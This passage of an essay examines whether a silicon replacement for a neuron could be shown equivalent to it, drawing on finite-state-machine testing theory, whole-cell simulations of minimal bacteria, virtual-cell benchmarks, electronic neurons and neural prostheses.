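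A defender of the replacement argument also has to say which details a copy must match, not only how many. A chip could match a neuron's timing to a microsecond and have no metabolism, while a neuron from another animal might have nearly the same metabolism but respond several milliseconds late. Godfrey-Smith allows that a robot can genuinely perceive and learn in a coarse sense, but he thinks the finer functional properties of living systems matter too, including the signalling inside each cell and the way cells maintain themselves and control their boundaries. His main example is that living systems change with use. Engineers can program such changes into a computer, so this example calls only for a more detailed specification. Self-maintenance is a stronger candidate for a property that only living things could have.

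The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta expects that the copy would have to be fine-grained. In a 2024 passage quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Chirimuuta writes that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate", and that this would mean going well beyond the electronic parts in Chalmers's story. The paper itself allows for a middle grain by defining duplication relative to a scientific model. In its example, a model of a forest fire divides the forest into squares that are empty, contain an unburned tree or contain a burning tree. At each step, an unburned tree next to a burning one catches fire, and a burning tree's square becomes empty.

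A computer program can simulate a forest relative to this model, because its numbers follow the same pattern as the trees. A duplicate must also have the properties that the model refers to, and change through the same causes, so it needs real trees that set one another alight. But it can differ from the original in anything the model leaves out, such as the species of tree. On this definition, an electronic device might duplicate a neuron relative to a simple model of neural computation, and *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that some analogue chips are candidates. This standard is stricter than Chalmers's in one way, because he allows any kind of property to play each role.

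Every model has its own level of detail, so an intermediate level is easy to find. Finding a model that includes everything relevant is harder. The forest model, for example, leaves out the wind, so a second forest could match the first on every variable in the model and still burn quite differently in a storm. A test for closure could reveal this, because information about the wind would improve predictions of where the fire goes next. An engineer could look for missing variables in a model of the brain in the same way, by checking whether finer details improve predictions of what a person does. Experience is harder to check, because the engineer can learn about it only from what the person says and does.

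## What tests on a cell can establish

To test whether a specification of one neuron leaves anything out, an engineer can stimulate the neuron and compare its response with what the specification predicts. But even a thousand matches in a row do not guarantee that the next test will match. Jaeger concludes that there is "no way of knowing" whether a replacement captures every function that might matter. Mathematicians have studied a precise form of this problem since the 1950s. Their results support his conclusion when the tester knows nothing about the machine, but not when the number of its internal states has a known limit.

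### Moore's theorem

Edward F. Moore's paper "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) deals with machines that have a finite number of states. An experimenter can feed such a machine inputs and watch its outputs but cannot look inside. Moore proved that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart.

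*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why a finite set of tests cannot rule out every faulty device. Suppose the longest test has N inputs. A faulty device could contain a copy of the correct one, plus a counter that makes it give wrong outputs after N inputs. It would pass every test. Longer tests would not help, because a device with a bigger counter could pass those too. The toy neuron that tired after a hundred cycles was a device of this kind.

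Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, points out that observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but can never show that it has no more. In Fields's example, a Geiger counter might give the same reading one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source four times as strong, and an observer with no other instrument could not tell which source was there. An engineer who records only a neuron's voltage similarly cannot tell whether it is also releasing a peptide.

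### When a finite test is enough

Moore's conclusion was about a "completely unknown machine". In 1973 M. P. Vasilevskii proved that fairly short tests are enough if the tester knows a limit on the number of states. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow 1978) gave a practical way to construct such tests. Chow worked at Bell Laboratories and wanted to check designs for systems such as telephone exchanges. Much like the engineer, Chow had a design on paper that might be wrong, and knew the correct version only by how it should respond to given inputs.

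Computer scientists call the procedure the W-method. It has three steps:

1. For each state in the design, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it from the starting state.
2. Find a set of input sequences that tells any two states apart by their outputs.
3. Go to each state in turn, feed in every possible sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and then apply the sequences from step 2. Here k is the number of extra states that the unknown machine might have.

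*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) states that a machine that passes these tests and has at most k more states than the specification is equivalent to it on all infinitely many possible inputs.

A turnstile makes a convenient example. It starts locked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again. Extra coins have no effect. The design has two states, and a push tells them apart. If the real turnstile also has at most two states, these tests are enough:

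| Inputs | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| push, push | stays shut, stays shut |
| coin, coin, push | nothing, nothing, opens |
| coin, push, push | nothing, opens, stays shut |

Any two-state turnstile that starts each test in its initial state and passes all three will always work correctly, because the tests check how it responds to each input in each state and which state comes next.

But suppose the real turnstile has a third state, so that after letting one person through, it takes every later coin without unlocking. It passes all three tests, and only a longer one (coin, push, coin, push) reveals the fault. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of tests from three to six, and each further state doubles the number.

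The method's guarantee depends on how many extra states the tester allows for, and Chow says this number has to come from "human judgment". Lee and Yannakakis list other common assumptions in *Conformance Testing*, including that the specification and the unknown machine accept the same inputs. If the engineer leaves ketamine off the list of inputs, no number of tests on the other inputs will show how the neuron responds to it.

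Another assumption is that the machine does not change during the experiment. A neuron does change, and if what it has learned counts as part of its state, the tester has many more states to check. The tests also have to start from the same state, and nobody can return a neuron to exactly the state it was in before the first test. Lee and Yannakakis describe methods that don't need a reliable reset, but they require a specification in which every state can be reached from every other. A neuron may not meet that requirement, because it can grow new synapses or die between tests.

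Neurons are also noisy, but Chow's method is for machines that always respond the same way from the same state. Kocsis and colleagues extend it to machines that may respond in any of several ways. A tester would also have to repeat the tests and use statistics to check how often a neuron gives each response.

### A cell with a hundred switches

Even with a known limit, the tests may take too long. Let n be the number of states in the specification, m the largest number the real system might have, and p the number of possible inputs. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the total length of the tests, in the worst case, as roughly

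p^(m − n + 1) × n³.

If the system has no extra states, this is p × n³, which is manageable for small machines. One of Chow's examples, a simplified part of a telephone system with 11 states and five inputs, needed 135 tests with an average of four inputs each.

A cell is much larger. Suppose it contained only 100 two-way switches, such as genes that are on or off and proteins with or without a phosphate group. If every combination were possible, the cell would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, states. A tester who visited a new state every millisecond would need about three billion times the age of the universe to visit them all once, and the formula requires far more than one visit to each.

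Testing is even harder if the specification leaves out a switch. Suppose the specification has ten switches, and therefore 1,024 states, but the cell has an eleventh. The cell then has 2,048 states, so the tester has to allow for 1,024 extra ones. With only two possible inputs, the first factor in the formula is 2¹⁰²⁵, a number with 309 digits. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty and says that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

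A limit on the number of states is therefore not much use by itself. Peleska (2008) points out that any real computer has a finite number of states because its hardware is finite, but the number is far too large for anyone to prove by testing that two computers are equivalent.

The worst case is a machine like a combination lock, whose hidden states show up only after one long, exact sequence of inputs. Most faults are easier to find. Vaandrager and Melse proved that the W-method detects any number of extra states if each is within k inputs of a state the tester knows how to reach. They mention a model of a program that manages internet connections, with 55 states and 13 inputs. Tests that extend two inputs beyond the known states would cover versions of it with up to 9,309 states.

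The number of inputs needed to reveal a neuron's unknown states therefore matters more than how many such states there are. If an extra switch flips after one or two stimuli, short tests will find it even if it doubles the number of states. But if each input lasts a millisecond, a change that appears only after a day without sleep takes about 86 million inputs to reveal. An engineer could reduce these to one by treating "keep the animal awake for a day" as a single input, but would first have to suspect that sleep might matter.

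### Opening the box

Moore's experimenter was not allowed to look inside the machine, but biologists can look inside a cell. In the simplest case, which Lee and Yannakakis discuss, a machine can report its current state on request, so the tester doesn't need long sequences of inputs to work it out. But even if a microscope could read every switch in a cell with a hundred of them, the tester would still have about 10³⁰ states to visit.

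Knowing how the parts are connected saves far more work. Suppose biologists had good evidence that the effect of each switch depends on the setting of at most one other. There are 4,950 pairs of switches, and each pair has four combinations of settings, so 19,800 tests would cover them all. If the switches interacted in threes, about 1.3 million tests would be enough. A laboratory with automated equipment could run either number of tests.

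Looking inside the cell also rules out many of the rival machines in Moore's proof. A device that misbehaves after a million inputs needs a part that keeps count, either at least 20 two-state switches or some quantity that builds up gradually, and biologists can look for that part. In the fruit fly's sleep neurons, reactive oxygen species are the quantity that builds up, and a biologist who understood that chemistry could have predicted the change in firing without waiting for it.

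Physical laws can justify claims that measurement alone never could. *Can You Prove Two Particles Are Identical?* considers the worry that two particles might differ by an amount too small for any instrument to have detected. Quantum theory gives an answer, because it predicts that identical particles behave differently from merely similar ones. When two identical photons arrive together from opposite sides of a half-silvered mirror, they always leave on the same side. Photons that differ in some way leave on different sides half the time. An engineer can therefore assume, without testing each one, that calcium ions of the same isotope are interchangeable.

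All this relies on the biology and physics being right. The claim that switches interact only in pairs would rest on a finite number of experiments, and biologists have no complete list of a neuron's parts and their interactions. Examining a cell's internal parts makes some hypotheses much more likely than others, as in most of science, but it does not give the kind of guarantee that Chow's theorem does.

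### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Jaeger also says people tend to miss "unconceived alternatives". The phrase comes from the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford, whose book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out all the others they can think of. This works only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argues that in the past they often had not. For example, Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's traits. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material, although this explanation fitted the evidence just as well.

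Stanford's problem is more troubling for the engineer than Moore's because it concerns serious possibilities that nobody has thought of. Recent examples from neuroscience include the unexpected role of astrocytes in the effects of noradrenaline. Moore's problem concerns possibilities that anyone can think of but has no reason to believe, such as a neuron that goes wrong after exactly a billion inputs.

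However, a test can reveal that the specification omits something the engineer had not thought of. Suppose a chip receives the same inputs as a living neuron and computes a response, but has no effect on the brain. If its response ever differs from the neuron's, the specification is wrong, whatever the reason. An engineer who checks 1,000 randomly chosen days and finds no mismatch can be 95 per cent confident that mismatches occur on fewer than about three days in a thousand.

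This evidence is useful but applies only to days like those in the sample. If the patient never had an anaesthetic during the trial, the result is little evidence of what will happen during surgery. The chip also has to receive everything that affects the neuron, and the engineer has to record everything the neuron does that affects other cells. The engineer could miss an unknown chemical signal both as an input to the neuron and as an output from it.

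Stanford's argument is also weaker where researchers have good reason to think they have covered the plausible options. Darwin had no list of possible mechanisms of heredity, whereas biologists can search the worm's genes for those likely to encode neuropeptide receptors. They might still miss a receptor of an unfamiliar kind, but they are much less likely to be surprised than Darwin was.

### What other replacements have to show

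All of these doubts also apply to things other than cells. Fields applies Moore's theorem to every observed physical system, which would include the planks in the ship of Theseus. Jaeger sees "No problem" with replacing the planks, but a new plank may pass every inspection and still have a hidden flaw that causes a leak years later. Shipwrights accept this risk because they know how oak behaves and can replace the plank again.

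Drug regulators have had to decide how much evidence of equivalence is enough. A company that wants to sell a generic pill usually has to show that it contains the same active ingredient as the original and delivers it to the blood in a similar way. In a typical trial, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers compare the total amount of the drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, American and European regulators normally require the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two versions to fall entirely between 80 and 125 per cent. The company has to show that any difference is probably too small to matter, because no trial could prove that the two pills are exactly equal.

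This standard sometimes fails. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a 300-milligram generic version of the antidepressant bupropion based on a trial of the 150-milligram tablet. Patients complained that the larger tablet did not work as well as the original drug. The agency sponsored a trial of the larger tablet, found in 2012 that it was not equivalent to the original, and had it taken off the market. In 1998 the maker of the anaemia drug Eprex replaced a stabilising ingredient but kept the active ingredient the same. Over the next few years, an unusual number of patients developed antibodies that stopped them making red blood cells. Researchers still disagree about the exact cause.

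In the United States, aviation authorities accept two kinds of evidence for a spare part. The manufacturer can show that its design is identical to one already approved, or use tests and calculations to show that the part meets the safety requirements. A silicon neuron differs in design from a living cell, so it could qualify only through tests and calculations.

Transplant surgeons check that a donor's heart works and that the patient's immune system is unlikely to reject it immediately. They do not require it to be equivalent to the original heart, and they know it will behave differently. The operation cuts the heart's nerves, so afterwards it usually beats faster at rest and responds more slowly to exercise. Patients accept this because going without a transplant would be worse.

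We can never be sure that a replacement is equivalent, but by the standards of these fields that is no reason to reject it. Jaeger challenges defenders of the argument to "Do the swaps!", but a successful swap would be one more finite test, and a difference might still appear later. If he would accept a successful swap as good evidence, he cannot also insist that equivalence requires certainty.

Still, a silicon neuron would need stronger evidence than a generic pill. The pill contains the same molecule as the original, but the chip, like the ceramic screwdriver, is a copy in another material and may lack properties that nobody thought to test. Regulators also know roughly how much a drug's concentration can vary before patients notice, and nobody has worked out a similar margin for the parts of a brain. The replacement would also be irreversible once the surgeon discarded the original neurons,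 whereas a patient can stop taking a bad pill.

These are reasons to demand more evidence about a chip, but they don't suggest that such evidence is impossible to get. Jaeger also claims that cells have no definite set of states. If that were true, cells would be a special case, because there would be no complete list of states for the tests to check.

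## How far cells have been modelled and neurons replaced

If any living cell has a finite specification, the simplest cell should have the shortest one. Biologists have come closest to a full description with JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium that has a synthetic genome and about a fortieth as many genes as a human.

### A cell with 473 genes

Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California announced the cell JCVI-syn3.0 in 2016. They started from a synthetic genome of 901 genes, copied from a bacterium that infects goats, and removed the genes that the cell could lose without dying or growing much more slowly. This left 473 genes, of which 438 code for proteins and 35 for RNA. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that at the time nobody could say specifically what 149 of these genes did.

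The number has since fallen. In 2022, JCVI put it at 92 of the 493 genes in JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger version of the cell. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026), Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues returned to the original cell and listed 56 proteins with no informative description. They compared the sequences and predicted shapes of these proteins with those of known ones and found a likely function or relative for 16, which leaves 40, or about 9 per cent of the cell's proteins.

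These counts use different standards. Of the original 149 genes, 84 had a general description, such as the type of reaction an enzyme speeds up, and about 65 had none. The figure of 56 is more comparable to the 65 than to the 149, so biologists seem to have made more progress on the genes that had a general description than on those that had none. The 16 new identifications are untested predictions. Several of the proteins resemble enzymes but have lost the part that would make them work, so the resemblance doesn't explain why the cell needs them.

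One of the 16 looks like an antitoxin, a protein that protects a bacterium from a toxin it makes itself. Hutchison's team had already deleted the gene for the matching toxin, so the antitoxin should be useless. But cells without it grow poorly, and Mushegian and colleagues suggest that it has another function. For some other genes, the explanation may be that disrupting them affects neighbouring genes.

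Which genes a cell needs depends on what it has to do. JCVI-syn3.0 can grow, but it doubles in two to three hours, compared with one hour for the cell with 901 genes, and it forms long filaments and odd bubbles. In 2021 researchers found that adding back seven genes restored normal division. A specification based only on survival would have omitted all seven, because each had seemed dispensable by that test. According to JCVI, nobody had known what five of them did.

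Hutchison's team built a working cell without understanding a third of its genes. They could do this because they copied the DNA and put it into a living bacterium, which supplied everything else, much like the toolmaker who copies a screwdriver in the same steel. Replacing this bacterium with a machine would require finding out what the remaining 40 proteins do. That is a limited task, since the genes are all known and biologists can delete them one at a time.

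### Simulating a whole cell

A whole-cell model is the closest thing in biology to the kind of description Chalmers's definition requires. It records the state of a cell, mostly as numbers of molecules, and uses rules to calculate how these numbers change over a short time. Repeating this calculation many times simulates the cell's life.

Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first such model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. They divided its activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. For metabolism, they calculated reaction rates that would balance the cell's supplies and needs. They modelled the making of RNA from genes as random events. According to *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, the processes run separately over short periods and affect one another through 16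 shared variables, including the number of each protein and the positions of proteins on the DNA. One cell takes about a day to simulate on one processor core. The model has 1,900 parameters, which the team collected from over 900 publications, according to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*.

The team simulated 128 normal cells, and *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* describes the results as completely consistent with measurements of doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression. Some agreement was to be expected, because the team had used data of this kind to set the parameters. Deleting genes was a harder test. When Karr and colleagues disrupted each gene in the model, its predictions about which genes the cell needs agreed with experiments 79 per cent of the time. *Designing minimal genomes using whole-cell models* repeated the deletions ten times for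 each of 359 protein-coding genes. For 41 of them, the simulated cell divided in some runs but not in others, so the model gives only a probability that the cell will divide.

*Understanding Metabolic Flux Behaviour in Whole-Cell Model Output* notes that the model has so many interacting parameters that researchers have to treat it as a black box, even though people wrote every rule in it. A complete specification of a cell might also be impossible for anyone to understand as a whole, but the replacement argument only requires that someone can build a part that follows the specification.

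Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois modelled JCVI-syn3A in more physical detail in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022). The model represents the small molecules of metabolism as smoothly varying concentrations, because the cell contains so many of them. It represents the copying of DNA and the production of RNA and proteins as random events, because the cell may have only one copy of a gene and a few copies of its RNA. In the more detailed version, large molecules also have positions and must drift into contact before they can react. This version includes 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate and over 7,200 reactions, but the group could run it for only eight cells and the first 20 minutes of their lives. A simpler, well-mixed version covered the full cell cycle.

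In the simpler version, the cell's surface area doubled in about 98 minutes on average, while real cells take about 105 minutes to double. The team had not set the simulated time in advance. In the detailed version, RNA molecules lasted about two minutes on average, which also agreed with a measurement, though one from a related species. But 33 of the 207 simulated cells ran out of a molecule they needed to take in sugar, and stopped growing. Restoring a gene that JCVI had deleted from the genome solved this problem in the simulation, but nobody had yet tried this in real cells.

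The 2022 model left out known regulatory proteins and the pinching that divides the cell in two. Many of its reaction rates came from other species, and its starting concentrations came mostly from *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium. It also had less DNA copying in progress than real cells do.

Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, filled several of these gaps. Their model follows the cell in three dimensions from birth to division, and it reproduces the amount of DNA copying that the group measured. Yates (2026), in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, reports that the length of the simulated cell cycle came within two minutes of the real one on average. The group simulated 50 cells, and the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports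 that this took 15,000 hours of processor time on graphics chips. No two simulated cells were identical, so the model also predicts how much real cells vary.

A close match between a model and a real cell is weaker evidence when the modellers used measurements of real cells to guide the result. Images of real cells constrained how the simulated cell grew, so its shape is not independent evidence that the model is accurate. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* (2026) describes a clearer case in two earlier models of the inside of minimal cells. The chromosome spread through the whole interior, as it does in the real cells, but only because the modellers had placed the ribosomes, which make proteins, and then fitted the DNA into the remaining space. They had left out most of the cell's proteins and all electrical charge. JCVI-syn3A,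 one such cell, has an unusually large share of positively charged proteins, and these may be why its negatively charged chromosome spreads out.

The 2026 model is still not a full specification, because it averages over the motion of atoms and omits some interactions between molecules. The team also used placeholders for some genes of unknown function, according to a news summary reposted by CLÉiRIGh (2026), *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*. The model might therefore match the cell's timing in ordinary broth but fail to predict its behaviour under a stress that one of those genes helps it survive.

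It is also far too slow to serve as a replacement. Each simulation took up to six days to cover 105 minutes, so it ran up to about 80 times slower than the cell. The cell body of a neuron 20 micrometres across has about 125,000 times the volume of this bacterium, not counting its dendrites and axon. A chip that simulated a neuron's molecules in this way would need enormously more computing power, so engineers will have to find out which molecules they can ignore.

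### Learned models of human cells

Nobody has enough measurements to write out every reaction in a human cell. Many groups instead train neural networks on data from millions of cells and call the results virtual cells. Most of these models predict how much RNA a cell makes from each gene (its gene expression) after someone turns a gene up or down or adds a drug.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models on data from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. Simply adding the individual effects of the two genes in each pair predicted gene expression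 better than any of the seven models.

Adding works well because most effects do add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues checked 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a third gene whose activity the pair might change. The result differed detectably from the sum in only 5,035 of them, about 4 per cent. This is encouraging for attempts to specify a cell by studying its parts singly and in pairs, although the data come from one type of cancer cell and don't cover larger groups of genes. To improve on adding, a model would have to predict the exceptions, and none of the seven models found them better than a rule that predicted no change.

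Other tests have given similar results. On ten datasets, *Systema* (2025) found that predicting the average of all the altered cells did about as well as established models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) describes a competing method that uses no neural network. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks on which the large models do better, and describes the question as undecided.

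A model can score well on some measures by getting the general pattern right, while missing most of what is specific to one intervention. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, compared six predictive models and three simple baselines. On cells from donors that the models had not seen, the predictions of all nine correlated above 0.9 with the measured changes in expression. Yet the 50 genes that a model predicted would change most overlapped by only about 35 per cent with the 50 that did. For pairs of genes, the overlap stayed below 20 per cent for every model, even when both genes had appeared in the training data. In a test with unfamiliar drugs, two models got the direction of about 81 per cent of the changes right but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones.

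The annual Virtual Cell Challenge offers a more useful scale. Over 1,200 teams submitted results to the first, in 2025, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. For the second, the organisers measured the responses of six human cell lines and gave the teams no training data specific to the contest, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*. A team scores 0 if it predicts the same average response for every altered gene, and 1 if its predictions are as close to the measured responses as those of a second batch of the same cells would be. A score of 1 is close to the standard suggested by Chalmers's remarks about noise, that a copy has to stay within the range of what the original might have done.

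*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better entries in a virtual cell competition, a model that AI agents developed over 34 days with some human guidance. The agents ran 4,550 experiments and raised their score from 0.104 to 0.234, while the median on the public leaderboard was 0.071. On the three cell lines reserved for the final test, the model scored 0.220 and came 102nd of 807 teams. One of the agents' largest gains came after the researcher noticed that the model had been scoring zero for the size of its predicted responses.

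These scores show how little anyone can yet infer about an unfamiliar human cell from data on other cells. Copying a particular neuron is easier in that an engineer can study it directly. But a chip has to get voltages and timing right, which makes the task harder, since a list of RNA levels at one moment includes neither.

### Worm and fly brains

Most attempts to emulate a whole nervous system start from its wiring and use simple model neurons. In 2024 researchers in Beijing connected a model of 136 of the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain as integrate-and-fire units, identical except for their connections and whether they excited or inhibited others. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted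 many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown connection strengths until it could detect motion. Many of its simulated cells then responded as the real ones do. These results are impressive for models that leave out nearly everything in a cell, but they concern feeding, crawling and the first stages of vision over seconds. The fly models do not learn, age or sleep, and they omit the peptides and other signals that bypass synapses. They also represent a typical fly, so nobody could check them against the habits of the individual whose brain supplied the wiring.

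### Electronic neurons in living circuits

Engineers have been building artificial neurons for decades. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas made a silicon circuit that responded to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the cortex. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* shows recordings from the two side by side, but on different scales because the silicon neuron worked at roughly ten times the voltage.

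In 2000, Attila Szűcs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from the lobster's pyloric circuit. Their device followed a few equations that produce bursts like a pyloric neuron's but do not represent the cell's ion channels. Electrodes linked it to a living neuron in both directions, imitating a gap junction. Isolating the living neurons from the rest of the circuit had impaired their rhythm. Connecting the electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm, even when the device was set to oscillate irregularly by itself.

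In this experiment, as in the replacement argument, a device performed part of a neuron's function and the living neurons connected to it responded as usual. But the experiment tested only one function, keeping up a rhythm, in tissue outside the animal and for no longer than a recording session. The device could not release neurotransmitter or respond to the peptides that adjust this circuit in a living lobster. Pyloric circuits with very different settings can produce nearly the same rhythm, so the result is also weak evidence that the device resembled a pyloric neuron in other ways.

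In 2019, Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues aimed for a closer match. They recorded from two kinds of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus and one from the network that controls breathing. They used the recordings to estimate how each type of ion channel behaved, then built those values into analogue circuits. The circuits responded almost exactly like the neurons to a wide range of injected currents, and used about 140 billionths of a watt. The team compared voltages and did not connect the circuits to a brain. They injected current into each neuron at one point, so the experiment did not test how the circuits would handle thousands of synapses spread over dendrites. The recordings were also too short to show how the neurons would have changed over days.

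Since then, artificial neurons have come closer to real ones in their physical properties as well. In 2025 Shuai Fu and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst made one from tiny protein wires that bacteria produce. Its spikes had about the same voltage, energy and duration as a neuron's, and chemicals in the surrounding fluid changed how readily it fired. When the team connected it to living heart cells, its firing changed with the cells' activity. Signals passed only from the cells to the device, and the cells were not neurons.

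Some devices communicate with cells through chemicals. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* mentions a synapse that Scott Keene and colleagues built in 2020 between dopamine-releasing cells and an organic electronic device. The dopamine changed the strength of the connection. In 2022 Ting Wang and colleagues built a device that detects dopamine, processes the signal and releases its own dopamine from a heat-responsive gel, so it could both respond to living cells and activate them. However, the cells came from a rat tumour and were a common stand-in for neurons, and the device handled only one of the many chemicals that neurons exchange.

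The best demonstration that a signal can change its physical form comes from living worms. Montserrat Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had replaced a neurotransmitter with light. Their mutant worms could not send glutamate signals properly, so they failed to pull back from an unpleasant touch. The researchers restored this reflex by engineering one neuron to glow when its calcium rose and the next neuron to respond to the glow. The reflex evidently did not depend on glutamate as such. However, both neurons were still alive, and the experiment did not test whether glutamate did anything else at that synapse.

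### Prostheses for brain regions and senses

The experiment closest to Moravec's surgery used slices of rat hippocampus, where signals pass through three areas in turn. In 2006, Min-Chi Hsiao, Theodore Berger and colleagues cut the connections of the middle area, CA3. They had already measured how CA3 transformed random trains of pulses and built a chip that made the same transformation. Electrodes carried signals from the first area to the chip, and the chip's output to the third area, CA1. The responses in CA1 then resembled those in an intact slice. The chip replaced the function of thousands of cells at once, without a separate specification for any of them. But the experiment lasted no longer than the slice survived, and it could not show whether the chip would have supported memory, because a slice in a dish cannot remember anything.

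Berger's group later used the same approach in living rats. When a drug disrupted the hippocampus, the rats had trouble remembering which of two levers they had pressed. The group stimulated CA1 with the patterns a model predicted for a correct memory, and this restored much of the rats' performance.

In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a model of part of the hippocampus in people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes there so that doctors could locate their seizures. While a patient studied a picture, the model used activity in CA3 to predict how CA1 should fire if the patient was going to remember the picture. The researchers then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern. Patients' short-term memory for the pictures improved by 37 per cent, and they were also better at recognising pictures they had seen up to 75 minutes before. In 2024 Brent Roeder and colleagues tested a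 simpler method in 14 patients, using a fixed pattern for each category of picture. It clearly changed memory in only about a fifth of the cases they compared.

This device, often called a memory prosthesis, added stimulation to a working hippocampus and did not replace any cells. The patient's own neurons could therefore still perform any function the device left out. The researchers did not test whether it would help someone who had lost CA3, or study what remembering felt like with the device on.

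A chip has also stood in for a circuit that learns. In 2015 Roni Hogri and colleagues connected one to the areas that carry signals into and out of the cerebellum in anaesthetised rats. They gave the chip rules for changing the strength of its synapses, based on the cerebellum's own rules, but did not program in the response they wanted. After a sound was repeatedly paired with a puff of air to the eye, the chip learned to trigger a blink in response to the sound. This is a small counterexample to the idea that a fixed specification cannot cover a part that changes with use, though the experiment involved only one association, learned in one session.

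The cochlear implant has the longest record of any artificial replacement. It takes over the function of hair cells, which turn sound into nerve signals. Surgeons have implanted over a million of them, and many people have used theirs for decades. In a healthy inner ear, about 3,500 hair cells do most of this signalling, while an implant has at most about two dozen electrodes. Many users can still follow a telephone conversation. They usually have more trouble with melodies and noisy rooms, and new users often say that voices sound robotic.

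People with a cochlear implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two. Michael Dorman and colleagues played speech to the implant and altered versions of it to the good ear until the two sounded alike. This comes closer to Moravec's button than any experiment on the brain, and the patients notice a difference. The two ears differ in what they let the patients do as well as in how things sound, so these patients are not like Chalmers's Joe. The hair cells that the implant replaces are also outside the brain, and both supporters and critics of the replacement argument can accept that a person stays conscious when a sense organ is replaced.

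### Living cells in place of living cells

Some animals replace neurons naturally. Male canaries and zebra finches sing using a part of the forebrain called HVC, and the cells that carry its signals towards the vocal muscles die and are replaced in adult birds. In 1984, John Paton and Fernando Nottebohm found that some neurons born in adult canaries fired in response to sounds, which showed that new neurons join working circuits. A canary changes its song from year to year, but an adult zebra finch keeps much the same song even though some of these cells are new.

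In 2000 Constance Scharff and colleagues tested what happens when many of the cells die at once, using light to kill selected types of neuron in the HVC of adult zebra finches. When they killed the type that normally turns over, the birds produced more replacements of the same type, and the songs of some birds deteriorated and later recovered to varying degrees. Killing a type that does not normally turn over produced no replacements. The recovery suggests that new neurons can take part in a skill the bird learned before they formed. It doesn't prove this, because the surviving cells may have done some of the relearning, and nobody has shown that a new cell takes on the exact role of the one that died.

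Mammals replace few neurons in the cortex, if any, but the cortex can accept new ones. Susanne Falkner and colleagues (2016) killed some neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice, transplanted neurons from mouse embryos and watched them under a microscope for months. Within four to eight weeks, the new cells had the branches and spines of mature pyramidal cells. They received inputs from the same areas as the originals. At first they responded to many visual patterns, but over several more weeks they became as selective as their neighbours, and the researchers could no longer tell the two groups apart by their responses. The researchers did not test whether the mice saw better.

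Replacement neurons can come from another species. In 2024 Benjamin Throesch, Kristin Baldwin and colleagues put rat stem cells into very early mouse embryos, which grew into mice with rat neurons in their brains. In some of these mice, the researchers silenced or killed the mouse's own smell-sensing neurons. The rat neurons then carried information about odours, and the mice could find hidden food again, though not as well as mice with working mouse neurons. Rats and mice have evolved separately for at least ten million years, so their neurons differ in many details. The rat cells were present throughout development, so the experiment does not show that an adult brain would accept them equally well.

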